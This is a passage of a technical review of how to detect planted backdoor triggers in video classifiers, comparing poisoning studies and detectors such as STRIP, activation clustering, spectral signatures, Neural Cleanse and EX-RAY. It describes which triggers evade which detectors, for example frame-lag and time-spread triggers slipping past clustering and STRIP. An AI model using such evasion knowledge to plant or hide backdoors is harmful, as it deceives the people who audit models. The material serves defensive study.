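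Li and colleagues planted their faint trigger by strengthening ten neighbouring frequencies in the training clips. They then altered other frequencies in the test clips without retraining the networks. All four networks still responded when the altered frequencies were lower than those used in training. The attack success rate fell gradually as the frequencies rose. SlowFast's rate dropped quickly above frequency 50, while Res(2+1)D's stayed high. Li and colleagues call this response to mismatched triggers "collateral damage".

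They suspect that it comes from the way they made the trigger. After altering a video, the software cuts off pixel values that are too high or too low, which also changes other frequencies slightly, and the networks may have learned those changes too. Another possibility is that altering low frequencies does more damage, because they carry the broad shapes and lighting of a video. Running the same clips through clean models would show how much this contributes, but the published curves cover only poisoned models.

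Shuai and colleagues tested their driving model with near misses of its trigger, a yellow rider. A rider in blue vanished in 34.2% of sequences and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%, far less often than the yellow rider. They conclude the model had learned the specific trigger. But the near misses still vanished in more than a third of sequences, and the published figures don't include how often the clean model loses a blue rider or a yellow bicycle. If it loses them as often as it loses the yellow rider, 18.8% of the time, poisoning accounts for only about 15 to 21 percentage points of those rates.

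A model poisoned with two-frame freezes may also respond to freezes of three or four frames, and its response may fade as the freezes become less like the planted ones. Real buffering varies in length, so a model that learned its rule from live streams should also respond to a wide range of freezes. A broad response therefore fits either a planted trigger or an ordinary error learned from buffering. A very narrow response, for instance only to freezes of exactly two frames at one point in the clip, would be hard to explain by buffering and would favour a planted trigger.

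### Place, time and order

Moving the cue can show whether the model learned it in only one position. The investigator can try a logo in all four corners and the centre, or put stutter at the start, middle and end of the clip. Genuine logos also have a fixed position, so a fixed position doesn't point to sabotage. Planted patches can also move. Hammoud and colleagues trained models with a patch that jumped to a new position in every frame, and it worked about as well as a fixed one.

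When a trigger appears in a recording can matter a great deal, at least for event cameras. In *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), triggers worked less well the later they appeared, and larger triggers needed fewer frames. In *Temporal Poisoning*, one trigger compressed all the activity in a recording into one of 16 time steps. For hand gestures, the attack success rate was 82% with the burst at the start, 80% at the end and only 18% in the middle. The researchers used the same position in training and testing, so these figures show where a trigger is easy to plant, not what happens when an investigator moves it. A test at one position could still miss a planted response, so the service should try several.

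Shuffling the frames shows whether the model depends on their order. If a stuttering clip keeps the label "dancing" after shuffling, the model is probably reacting to something within the frames, such as compression damage, or to the presence of identical frames anywhere in the clip. If the label changes back, the model is reacting to identical frames only when they are next to each other. Neither result does much to show whether the cue was planted, because a model could learn the same rule from a poisoned archive or from one that nobody tampered with.

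Shuffling frames also needs its own control, because it can cause errors in smooth clips. Even a model that handles most disturbances well needs this control, since the new order can itself act as a trigger. Miah and colleagues reached success rates near 100% with a trigger that only swapped pairs of frames, and a single swap in a ten-frame recording was enough.

### Comparison with clean models

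All these variations would be more informative if the investigator knew how clean models respond to them. *Temporal Poisoning* reports this for cues that change only the timing. The researchers applied three timing changes to event-camera recordings of handwritten digits and counted how often a network predicted the target class. The clean-model figures are averages over three models.

| Timing change | Clean models | Poisoned models |
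|---|---|---|
| All activity squeezed into one time step | 0.00% | 100% |
| Activity moved towards the start | 0.53% | 69% |
| Whole recording shifted in time | 1.18% | 22% |

In the digit experiment, the clean models hardly ever produced the planted response. But digits are easy to classify, and the researchers chose the target class in advance, whereas the service should count whichever wrong class is most common in each reference model. The three clean models averaged 0.53% with a standard error of 0.41 points, so at least one must have produced the response clearly more often than another. Using a single reference model could easily have given a misleading figure.

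With enough reference models, the investigator can use a rank test. Suppose the service has 19 clean models that are comparable with its own. Its own model sends 80% of stuttering clips to one wrong class, and none of the others sends more than 35%. If the suspect were just another clean model, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance of coming top would then be 1/20, which is the one-sided rank p-value of 0.05. In general,

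p = (1 + r) / (1 + k),

where k is the number of reference models and r is the number that respond at least as strongly as the suspect. If one of the 19 matched the suspect, p would be 0.10.

The test makes no assumption about how clean models' responses are distributed, but it requires many clean models. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99, and the three in the digit experiment could not give a p-value below 0.25. The test also doesn't account for the size of the gap between the suspect and the clean models, so a suspect at 36% would get the same p-value as one at 80%. With 19 reference models, the likelihood ratio for a suspect that ranks first cannot exceed 20, even if every poisoned model would rank first.

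To be comparable, the reference models need the same design as the suspect, similar classes and the same kind of training, since differences in training settings can distort the comparison even among clean models. The way the service chose the suspect can also distort it. If the service runs 20 classifiers and investigates the one that responds most strongly to stutter, that model will rank first whether or not anyone planted a trigger.

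An accidental pattern in the training data could produce the same result. Reference models trained on ordinary dance clips would have no basis for linking stutter with dancing, so a model trained on buffering live streams would probably outrank all 19 of them. The p-value of 0.05 would then correctly indicate that the model is unusual, but it would be poor evidence of sabotage.

For a more useful comparison, the service could collect clean clips, add realistic buffering to as many dance clips as might plausibly have had it in the archive, and train 19 reference models on them. If these models also labelled about 80% of stuttering fights "dancing", the archive would be a sufficient explanation. If they mislabelled only 20%, the archive alone would be a less likely explanation and relabelled fights a more plausible one. The comparison could not detect an employee who added equally realistic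 stutter to real dance clips.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a planted trigger with an honest quirk, such as the live-stream archive, and with a general weakness. A general weakness is a natural vulnerability that doesn't come from a link between the cue and a class in the training data. The rows for dose, near misses and position overlap because all three results depend on how broadly the model learned the cue, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

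| Test | Planted trigger | Honest quirk | General weakness | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and removing the cue | Label changes with the cue | Same | Same | Strong for cause, none for origin |
| Predicted class | Usually one class, but several are possible | The class that accompanies the cue in the data | Scattered, or a class that other damage also favours | Good evidence that each can favour one class |
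| Unrelated true classes | All of them, or only those the attacker chose | Probably strongest where clips resemble the target class | Varies | Good for planted triggers, little for the others |
| More frames or greater strength | Depends on the dose used in training | Follows the doses common in the data | Usually grows with the damage | Limited, with no clean model in the main video test |
| Near misses | Often work, with a gradual decline | Often work, because real cues vary | Often work | Moderate for planted triggers, but clean comparisons are missing |
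| Moving the cue | Depends on the positions used in training | Depends on the positions in the data | Probably little change | Weak, and mostly from event cameras |
| Shuffling the frames | Response disappears if it depends on order | Same | Same | Mostly reasoning, with few direct tests |
| Clean reference models | Suspect usually far above them | Suspect above them unless they share the quirk | Suspect within their range | Moderate, from event cameras and a driving model |

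## Statistical signs in predictions and internal activations

The probes described so far start from a candidate cue. Three older tests, developed on images and text, look for traces of a trigger without knowing what it is, but all three can also flag data that nobody has tampered with. STRIP measures how certain the model's predictions are. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a clip.

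### STRIP: blending a clip with others

A trigger that overrides everything else in a picture should still do so when a second picture is laid over the first. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a test for images. On video it works as follows:

1. Choose a number of clean clips at random, for example 100.
2. Blend the suspect clip with each of them, frame by frame, like a double exposure.
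3. Run the blends through the model and record the probability it gives each class.
4. Calculate the average entropy of these predictions, a measure of uncertainty.
5. Flag the suspect clip if the entropy is below a cut-off.

If yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n, and there are N blends, the average entropy in bits is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

With the video service's 50 classes, a model that assigned every class the same probability would score log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A model that assigned "dancing" a probability of 98% for every blend, and split the remaining 2% evenly among the other classes, would score about 0.25 bits.

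Setting the cut-off requires only clean examples. The investigator measures their entropies, fits a bell curve to them and picks the value that, say, 1% should fall below. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 and the cut-off was 0.28. None of the 2,000 triggered images had an entropy above 0.00000001. Gao and colleagues tried five combinations of data set and trigger in their main experiments. At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of them and 1.85% in the fifth.

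The formula measures how certain each prediction is, not whether the predictions agree, so a model that confidently labelled one blend "cooking" and the next "swimming" would also get a low score. An investigator should therefore check whether the blends of a flagged clip all receive the same label.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any input and still works after that input is blended with another. The first assumption fails if the trigger affects only some classes. Gao and colleagues planted one that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed, but they concluded that a defender with no triggered examples would probably miss the attack. The contractor's employee might have planted a similar trigger that works only on fights. A stuttering fight blended with a cooking clip may no longer look enough like a fight to activate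 it.

Some cues learned from ordinary training data could survive blending too. A bright channel logo or a weather map may still be visible under a second clip, and if the model relies on it, the prediction will stay certain. But many natural vulnerabilities seem too fragile to survive blending. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* tested STRIP on normally trained image networks, using triggers found by optimisation. At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP caught more than 80% of the images carrying a patch-like trigger in only 3 of 20 networks. The paper attributes this to natural triggers being made up of ordinary learned features, which get lost among the ordinary features of the second picture.

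### Activation clustering: splitting a class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for poisoned examples in the training set. They assume that a poisoned network gives real and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It would label a real dance clip "dancing" because of the movement, and a relabelled fight "dancing" because of the stutter. This difference should appear in the activations of the last hidden layer.

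The investigator trains the model on the suspect data, runs every training clip through it and records those activations. The next steps apply to one label at a time. A technique called independent component analysis first reduces each clip's activations to about ten numbers. An algorithm called 2-means then divides the clips into two groups, C₁ and C₂, with centres μ₁ and μ₂, so as to make the total squared distance from the centres as small as it can:

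Σ‖a − μ₁‖² over the clips in C₁ + Σ‖a − μ₂‖² over the clips in C₂,

where a is the list of reduced activations for one clip.

The algorithm always produces two groups, even when nobody has poisoned the data, so the split itself is not evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to judge it:

- **Size.** Poisoned examples should form a group about as large as their share of the class, while clean classes should split more evenly. In the experiments, 15% poisoning usually gave a split of 15% to 85%, but some clean classes split 30% to 70%.
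- **Silhouette score.** For each clip, this compares the average distance d₁ to clips in its own group with the average distance d₂ to clips in the other group. The score is (d₂ − d₁)/max(d₁, d₂), averaged over all clips. A high score means that the groups are well separated, and the smaller one is then the suspect.
- **Reclassification.** The investigator retrains the model without one group and uses the new model to label that group. The number of clips that get their original label is divided by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 suggests poisoning.

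On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the groups matched the clean and poisoned examples almost perfectly. Deciding whether a class was poisoned at all was harder. Chen and colleagues recommend a silhouette cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. Of the ten classes they report, eight scored above 0.10 when poisoned and three did when clean, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7. Seven scored above 0.15 when poisoned and none did when clean, although ten clean classes are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

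Reclassification separated poisoned groups from clean ones perfectly in these experiments, with ratios of at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. It would also be the most useful of the three methods for the video service. A model retrained without the relabelled fights should label them "fighting", while one retrained without the live-stream archive should still recognise real dances. But reclassification would not distinguish carelessly mislabelled clips from the relabelled fights, or real dances with planted stutter from the archive.

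Chen and colleagues checked whether varied classes would confuse the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with other digits and still identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly. They suspect this works because the network never had to learn the differences between digits that shared a label. An accidental shortcut is harder to tell from a planted trigger. If some dance clips come from buffering live streams, the network may recognise those by their stutter and the others by their movement. The class then contains two groups that the network gives the same label for different reasons, as it would after poisoning.

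Poisoned examples can also fail to form a group distinct from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that CIFAR-10 images poisoned by altering a single pixel are not well separated from clean images.

### Spectral signatures: scoring along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine the activations for one label at a time, but they score each example instead of dividing the class into groups. Let R(xᵢ) be the activations for example i and R̄ their average over the class. The method finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, then gives each example the score

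τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Each example's score is its squared distance from the class average, measured along v alone. If a small group lies far from the rest, v points more towards that group, and its members get high scores. The investigator removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, with ε below one half, and the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. A sufficient condition is

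‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μs are the average activations of the two groups. At 10% poisoning, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 1% about 24.5σ. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The condition does not depend on how the smaller group arose, so an untampered batch of clips from one platform or broadcaster could meet it just as poisoned clips could.

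Tran and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier by adding as few as 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In their experiments, their detection method often found every poisoned image. After they removed the detected images and retrained the model, its error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

The method is designed to clean a training set, not to show whether anyone poisoned it. It removes 1.5 times the largest expected share of poisoned examples from every class. If the service allowed for 10% poisoning, it would discard 150 of every 1,000 clips under each label, even if none were poisoned. The amount of variation along v is not a reliable sign of poisoning, because every clean class also has a main direction of variation. In one experiment, the top singular value, which measures this variation, rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when poisoned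 plane images were added to the bird class, but without a clean version of the class an investigator would not know what value to expect.

Poisoned clips that score low along v may still stand out along another direction. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that the top direction did not always expose poisoned examples in models that process program code, so it combined the top ten directions.

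### Results on video classifiers

Hammoud and colleagues tried STRIP and activation clustering on the poisoned classifiers described earlier, as did Li and colleagues. Neither group tried spectral signatures. The table shows the percentage of poisoned clips that each test caught on UCF-101, with I3D results from Hammoud and colleagues and SlowFast results from Li and colleagues.

| Trigger | Clustering, I3D | Clustering, SlowFast | STRIP, SlowFast |
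|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 33.8 | 0.0 | 93.5 |
| Overlaid picture | not reported | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| Stripes | 34.2 | 34.9 | 98.8 |
| Slight warping | not reported | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Frequency pattern in each frame | 34.1 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Pattern spread over time | not tested | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Frame lag | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Motion blur | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Clean clips wrongly flagged | 12.8 to 15.2 | 7.8 to 11.6 | 15 |

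STRIP works well on triggers that are easy to see. For the patch, the overlaid picture and the stripes, a flagged clip is more than six times as likely to be triggered as clean, assuming triggered and clean clips are equally common. For the three fainter triggers, it is only about 1.7 times as likely. The false alarm rate is 15%, compared with the 1% that Gao and colleagues used, so a service that checked 10,000 clean uploads would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them.

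Hammoud and colleagues ran STRIP on glitch triggers and charted the entropies but did not give detection rates. The entropies of the glitch clips overlapped with those of clean clips, while the entropies of clips with the corner patch or the frequency pattern stood out. The frequency pattern therefore looks detectable in their study but mostly undetectable in Li and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues used a gentler version of the pattern that succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Hammoud and colleagues' study, so its effect may not have survived blending as well.

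Blending probably destroys the glitches too. A freeze consists of identical frames, but the second clip keeps moving, so the blended frames differ. A sharp second clip also restores some of the edges that blur removed. The investigator could preserve the freeze by freezing the second clip at the same moment, but that requires knowing the cue. An investigator who knows the cue can run a simpler test by adding it directly to clean clips.

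Activation clustering did worse, catching none of the clips with frame lag or blur, even though the models had learned both triggers almost perfectly. It also flagged about 13% of clean clips. On I3D, clips poisoned with the corner patch were only about 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as clean clips. If a tenth of the inspected clips were poisoned, roughly four out of five flagged clips would be clean.

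### Why the studies disagree about the corner patch

Activation clustering detected a third of the corner-patch clips in one study and none in the other. The patch worked at least 98% of the time in both, so a network's failure to learn it does not explain the difference.

Hammoud and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%, and Li and colleagues used 20%. Both studies moved poisoned clips from across the data set into a single class. UCF-101 has 101 classes of similar size, so poisoning 20% of the clips in the other 100 would add about 20 classes' worth of clips to the target class. Poisoned clips would then outnumber real ones in that class by about 20 to 1, or by about 10 to 1 at the 10% rate.

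Li and colleagues followed the original rule and treated the smaller group as poisoned whenever the silhouette score exceeded 0.1. This rule works only when less than half of the class is poisoned. If about 95% is poisoned, even a perfect split leaves the unpoisoned clips in the smaller group, so the test flags them and passes every poisoned clip. Hammoud and colleagues also clustered the clips into two groups, but compared the groups' activations with those of clean test clips, which can reveal the poisoned group even when it is larger.

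The procedure is therefore a more likely explanation than the poisoning rate alone. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues do not report the sizes of the groups. The procedure also does not explain the partial success on stripes and warping, unless 2-means split the poisoned clips themselves, for instance by the kind of action they showed. The two studies also used different networks and different methods of reducing the activations. The SlowFast model with the patch was less accurate on clean clips (83.5%, compared with 94.0% for I3D), which may have made its activations less orderly.

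Neither experiment resembles the stuttering-clip case. If the employee relabelled half of the fights and all 50 classes are the same size, a third of the clips labelled "dancing" would be poisoned. That satisfies the original rule, and the method worked well on digits with a third of the data poisoned. The zeros for SlowFast are therefore weak evidence that clustering would fail for the service. The zero for frame lag is more worrying, because its procedure did not depend on which group was smaller.

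### How averaging over time hides a trigger

A test cannot detect a timing trigger if someone removes the timing before the test begins. *Temporal Poisoning*, the July 2026 study of event cameras, shows this exactly. Its triggers change when brightness events happen but not how many happen at each pixel. If X[t] holds the counts for time step t, the sum over all 16 steps,

R = X[1] + X[2] + … + X[16],

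is the same with and without the trigger. A pixel with one event in every step and a pixel with 16 events in the first step both have a total of 16. Any test that receives only R gets identical inputs, so no choice of cut-off can help.

The researchers planted three timing triggers in two kinds of spiking network on three data sets, and trained each of the 18 combinations three times. They set every detector to a false alarm rate of 1%, so random guessing would catch 1% of the triggered recordings.

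- STRIP caught 1% in all 18 combinations when it blended the totals. When it blended the recordings step by step, it caught at most 2% in 17 combinations and 8% in the other. Keeping the timing was not enough, because the second recording's events masked the change.
- Activation clustering averaged the activations over time. It caught nothing in any of the six combinations where the trigger squeezed all activity into one step. Two of its better averages, 33% and 67%, came with standard errors of 33 points, and the researchers do not count them as detections.
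- Spectral signatures used the same averages but caught every poisoned recording in three combinations and 83% in a fourth. It was unreliable elsewhere.

The success of spectral signatures shows that averaging over time loses less information after the network has processed the recording. A spiking neuron carries some of its state from one step to the next, so a burst of events can change its average firing rate, which then retains some information about timing.

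The method might have succeeded only by detecting training edits, because the clean recordings had gone through random edits and the poisoned ones had not. The researchers ruled this out in the two combinations they could check. Edited and unedited clean recordings were indistinguishable, and poisoned recordings still stood out from clean ones when both had been edited. A service that compares clips from two suppliers needs a similar check, because differences in resizing or compression could also make the two sets distinguishable.

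To see what can be detected from timing alone, the researchers built a detector that doesn't use the model. It calculates the share of a recording's events in each time step, then measures how concentrated the activity is, how far its pattern departs from the clean average and whether it has shifted in time. It sets its limits from 2,000 clean recordings. The detector caught every recording with activity squeezed into one step or moved towards the start, and 93% to 94% of those shifted in time.

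These figures make the detector look better than it is, because the researchers chose the measurements with such triggers in mind, and an attacker who knew the measurements could try to keep them normal. The detector also responds to unusual timing whether or not the timing affects the model. It caught nearly all of the time-shifted recordings, even though the time shift hardly ever produced a working backdoor, with an attack success rate of at most 22%.

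In ordinary video, the service could measure how much each frame differs from the one before. A freeze produces differences at or near zero, so this would find stuttering clips far more reliably than STRIP. But it would find stuttering clips from the live-stream archive just as easily. Averaging a clip's frames would hide most of a short freeze. Some trace would remain because the repeated frames replace others. I3D and SlowFast average their features over time before the last layer, which may be one reason clustering missed frame lag.

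### Newer detectors

No detector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested on ordinary video classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that video tasks require defences that account for time.

*BadAction*, a paper on video generation, reports the closest recent test. It tried two detectors on 100 triggered and 100 clean samples. Both detectors were designed for diffusion models, which generate pictures or video by gradually removing noise. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, one detector caught 50% of the triggered samples and the other caught 18%. Triggers that combined the user's control inputs with another kind of input were harder to detect than triggers that used control inputs alone. These detectors look for signs specific to generators, so their catch rates are a poor guide to how well a test for classifiers would work.

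### Positive and negative results as evidence of origin

The likelihood ratios above compare triggered clips with ordinary clean ones. To judge whether a cue was planted, the service needs figures that compare planted triggers with equally strong cues that arose unintentionally. Nobody has published those figures for video.

STRIP caught at least 98% of triggered images in all five of the main experiments by Gao and colleagues. With natural triggers, it caught more than 80% in only 3 of the 20 normally trained networks. If both sets of models were typical, a catch rate above 80% would be about seven times as likely with a planted trigger as with a natural one. This rough estimate is probably too high for video. The samples are small and use different data sets, and the natural triggers came from an optimiser. A logo that is a valid predictor of a class could dominate a blended image as thoroughly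 as a planted patch.

A positive result from activation clustering or spectral signatures is weaker evidence of a planted trigger, because both tests respond to any group of clips that the network treats differently. If the "dancing" clips split into a stuttering third and a smooth two-thirds, the split shows that stutter affects the model's activations, which the probe had already shown. The result is still useful because it identifies clips to inspect. Both tests use the same activations, so their agreement does not count as two independent findings.

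The meaning of a negative result depends on the suspected cue. Under the conditions of Li and colleagues, a clip that passes STRIP is about 13 times as likely to be clean as to carry a corner patch, if the two were equally likely beforehand. For their time-spread trigger, passing lowers the odds that the trigger is present by only about 13%. With frame lag, activation clustering passed every poisoned clip and about 87% of clean ones, so passing makes a clip slightly more likely to be poisoned. These ratios apply to single clips, and testing 50 clips that share the same stutter does not give 50 independent results.

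For the stuttering clips, a negative result from STRIP or clustering should therefore hardly change the service's estimate of how likely sabotage is. Even a reliable negative would not by itself favour an accidental cause, since a model that learned to respond to stutter from buffering live streams might get the same results on these tests as a poisoned one.

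## Reconstructing a trigger and comparing it with natural class differences

STRIP needs a clip that carries the trigger, and clustering needs the training set. A company that bought a finished classifier may have neither. Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some correctly labelled clean examples. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known method, for image classifiers, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They expected that in a model with a small planted trigger, a small change would move almost any picture to the target class, while moving pictures to any other class would take a much larger change.

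### The search and its size penalty

Neural Cleanse takes one class at a time and treats it as the possible target. It searches for a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel position. Applying both to a picture x produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the picture stays as it was. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the picture. Over a set of clean pictures, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

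ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · Σ|m|.

Here f is the model, y is the possible target class, and ℓ measures how far the model's prediction is from y. The second term adds up the mask, so it penalises large triggers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could cover every picture with an example of the target class. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger still made the model classify more than 99% of the pictures as y.

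### The anomaly index

The search gives one trigger size per class, and the investigator then has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which one extreme value hardly affects. The investigator finds the median size, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is

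|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

If the sizes follow a bell curve, the constant 1.4826 scales the index to roughly the number of standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has seven classes and the search finds triggers of 12, 50, 55, 60, 62, 65 and 70 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 5. The 12-pixel trigger has an index of 48/7.4, or 6.5, and the 50-pixel trigger has an index of only 1.3.

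Wang and colleagues tried the method on six poisoned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were below 2. Two of the poisoned models shared a clean counterpart, so only five clean models were tested. None of the five raised a false alarm, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 45%.

A fixed threshold also isn't adjusted for the number of classes. If trigger sizes followed a bell curve, 2.3% of clean classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the median, so a clean model with 50 classes would have about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. Real trigger sizes can depart from this curve. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it predicts about 29 false alarms, but the clean version had none and the poisoned version had 23 besides the true target.

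*CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, replaces the fixed threshold with a p-value. It takes the most extreme score s among K classes, fits a distribution G to the other scores, and calculates

p = 1 − G(s)^(K − 1).

This p-value is the chance that the most extreme of K − 1 ordinary classes would score at least s. With 50 classes and scores that follow a bell curve, an index of 2 gives a p-value of about 0.68, and the index must exceed about 3.1 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

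### What the reconstructed trigger can and cannot show

A reconstructed trigger can differ from the planted one in size and position. In a digit classifier poisoned with a 16-pixel white square, Wang and colleagues recovered a slightly smaller patch in the same corner. In a face recogniser with a planted square of 3,481 pixels, they found a trigger about a tenth of that size in a different part of the picture.

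A better comparison is to retrain the model on correctly labelled pictures that carry the reconstructed trigger, then test whether the original trigger still works. In all six models, this reduced the original trigger's success rate from at least 97% to below 7%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the rate above 93% in four models but cut it to 11% and 0% in the other two, so the experiment needs clean retraining as a control. The video service could likewise retrain its model on correctly labelled clips that carry a reconstructed "dancing" trigger. If that stopped stutter from producing "dancing", and retraining on clean clips did not, the trigger and the stutter probably exploit the same weakness.

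Large triggers are harder to find, and so are selective ones, which work on only some classes. With traffic signs, the index dropped below the threshold once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. To find a selective trigger, the investigator has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which means 2,450 searches instead of 50 for the service's 50 classes. Wang and colleagues succeeded with this approach on one pair of digits.

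### Searching through video

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values. A clip of 32 such frames contains about 4.8 million, and every step of the search has to run whole clips through the network. Requiring the same pattern in every frame would reduce the trigger to the size of one picture. This would work for a logo, but the search would miss any trigger that changes over time.

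Li and colleagues tried three reconstruction methods on SlowFast models they had poisoned on UCF-101: Neural Cleanse; PT-RED, the 2019 detector that looks for a small added pattern; and TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse. To save computation, they searched only the first ten of the 101 classes, which included the true target. The table gives the anomaly index of the true target class.

| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
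|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Overlaid picture | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Stripes | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Slight warping | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| Frequency pattern in each frame | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Pattern spread over time | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Li and colleagues write that the three methods detected every trigger except the one spread over time. However, TABOR's index for the frequency pattern is 1.9, below their threshold of 2, so by their own rule TABOR missed that trigger too.

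The indices above 130 look overwhelming partly because of how Li and colleagues calculated them. They used the reciprocal of each trigger's size, which stretches differences between small triggers, and their description leaves out the constant 1.4826. The method they describe would give the 12-pixel trigger in the earlier example an index of 44 instead of 6.5. The threshold of 2 was meant for the original scale.

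Li and colleagues report no indices for clean models or for the nine other classes. Their results show that reconstruction can find frame-wise triggers in a video network, but readers cannot calculate a false alarm rate or a likelihood ratio from them. The index of 3.4 for the frequency pattern is especially hard to interpret because a clean model might reach the same value.

They also don't say whether the search used one pattern for all frames or a separate pattern for each. This matters for the index of 0.1, because a search restricted to one repeated pattern could not have reproduced a trigger spread over time. Even an unrestricted search might miss that trigger, because the trigger changes every pixel slightly and the size penalty discourages changes that cover the whole clip.

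The high index for warping is surprising, because a fixed pattern cannot warp a picture. The search must have found another small pattern that led to the same class. Li and colleagues suspect that this was a side effect of pixel clipping, and that clipping also explains why the mismatched triggers still worked on their models.

Retraining gave more mixed results. Li and colleagues retrained the classifiers using triggers reconstructed with PT-RED, then measured how often the original triggers still worked. The success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1% for warping and from 98.6% to 49.3% for the corner patch, but only from 99.4% to 84.9% for the overlaid picture. It stayed at 97.9% for the pattern spread over time. An index well above 2 therefore doesn't guarantee that the search has recovered the attacker's trigger.

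None of these searches suits stutter. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier methods assume a static pattern in the input and fail on triggers such as a change of image style. A freeze has no fixed pattern either. An investigator could search for freezes directly by replacing the formula for x′ with

x′ₖ = (1 − mₖ) · xₖ + mₖ · x′ₖ₋₁,

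where xₖ is frame k. If mₖ is 1, frame k becomes a copy of the one before it. For a 32-frame clip, the search would have only 31 numbers to adjust, and the size of the trigger would be the number of repeated frames. To interpret the result, the investigator would still need to know how few repeated frames are enough in clean models.

### EX-RAY: comparing two sets of features

Small triggers also exist in clean models. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a normally trained image classifier that labels 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco", another bird, when a 25-by-25-pixel patch is added. The patch shows what look like a junco's eyes and beak. Judged by size alone, the patch would be suspicious, but it consists of features that distinguish the two birds.

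EX-RAY checks for this after another scanner has reconstructed a trigger. It works on the features in one of the network's later layers. Let g be the part of the network up to that layer and h the rest, so that the model's prediction for an input x is h(g(x)). Let v be an example of the class under attack, V, and t an example of the target class, T. EX-RAY looks for a mask M, with a number from 0 to 1 for each feature, that satisfies two conditions:

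h( g(v) · M + g(t) · (1 − M) ) = V

h( g(v) · (1 − M) + g(t) · M ) = T.

In the first line, example t receives v's values for the features in the mask, and the model labels it V. In the second, v receives t's values for the same features, and the model labels it T. Swapping every feature would always produce these labels for correctly classified examples, so EX-RAY searches for the smallest mask that produces them.

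The method finds two such masks. M₁ separates clean examples of V from clean examples of T. M₂ separates clean examples of V from the same examples with the reconstructed trigger added. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

with β normally set to 0.8. The left side measures the overlap between the masks, and the right side is 80% of the smaller mask.

Suppose a layer has five features, and swapping the third and fifth between fight and dance videos makes the classifier label fights as dances and dances as fights. M₁ is then (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If a reconstructed trigger has the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9), the overlap is 1.9 and the cut-off is 0.8 × 1.9, or 1.52, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. If the mask is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as planted.

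The search can find different masks that have the same effect, so EX-RAY runs a second check, using each mask for the other mask's swap. If both masks produce the intended labels in more than 80% of cases in both directions, the trigger also counts as natural. EX-RAY clears a model only if all its reconstructed triggers count as natural.

Both conditions are necessary because a trigger can work by hiding features of V instead of adding features of T. In one clean model, masks that had to satisfy only the second condition shared only one entry, while masks that had to satisfy both had a lot in common.

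### How much a positive result is worth

The researchers tested EX-RAY on image classifiers from the programme that Reese and colleagues describe. The first set contained 276 models with planted polygon triggers and 552 clean models. The ABS scanner, which examines individual neurons to narrow down the possible targets before reconstructing a trigger, flagged 254 of the poisoned models and 218 of the clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced these numbers to 198 and 19.

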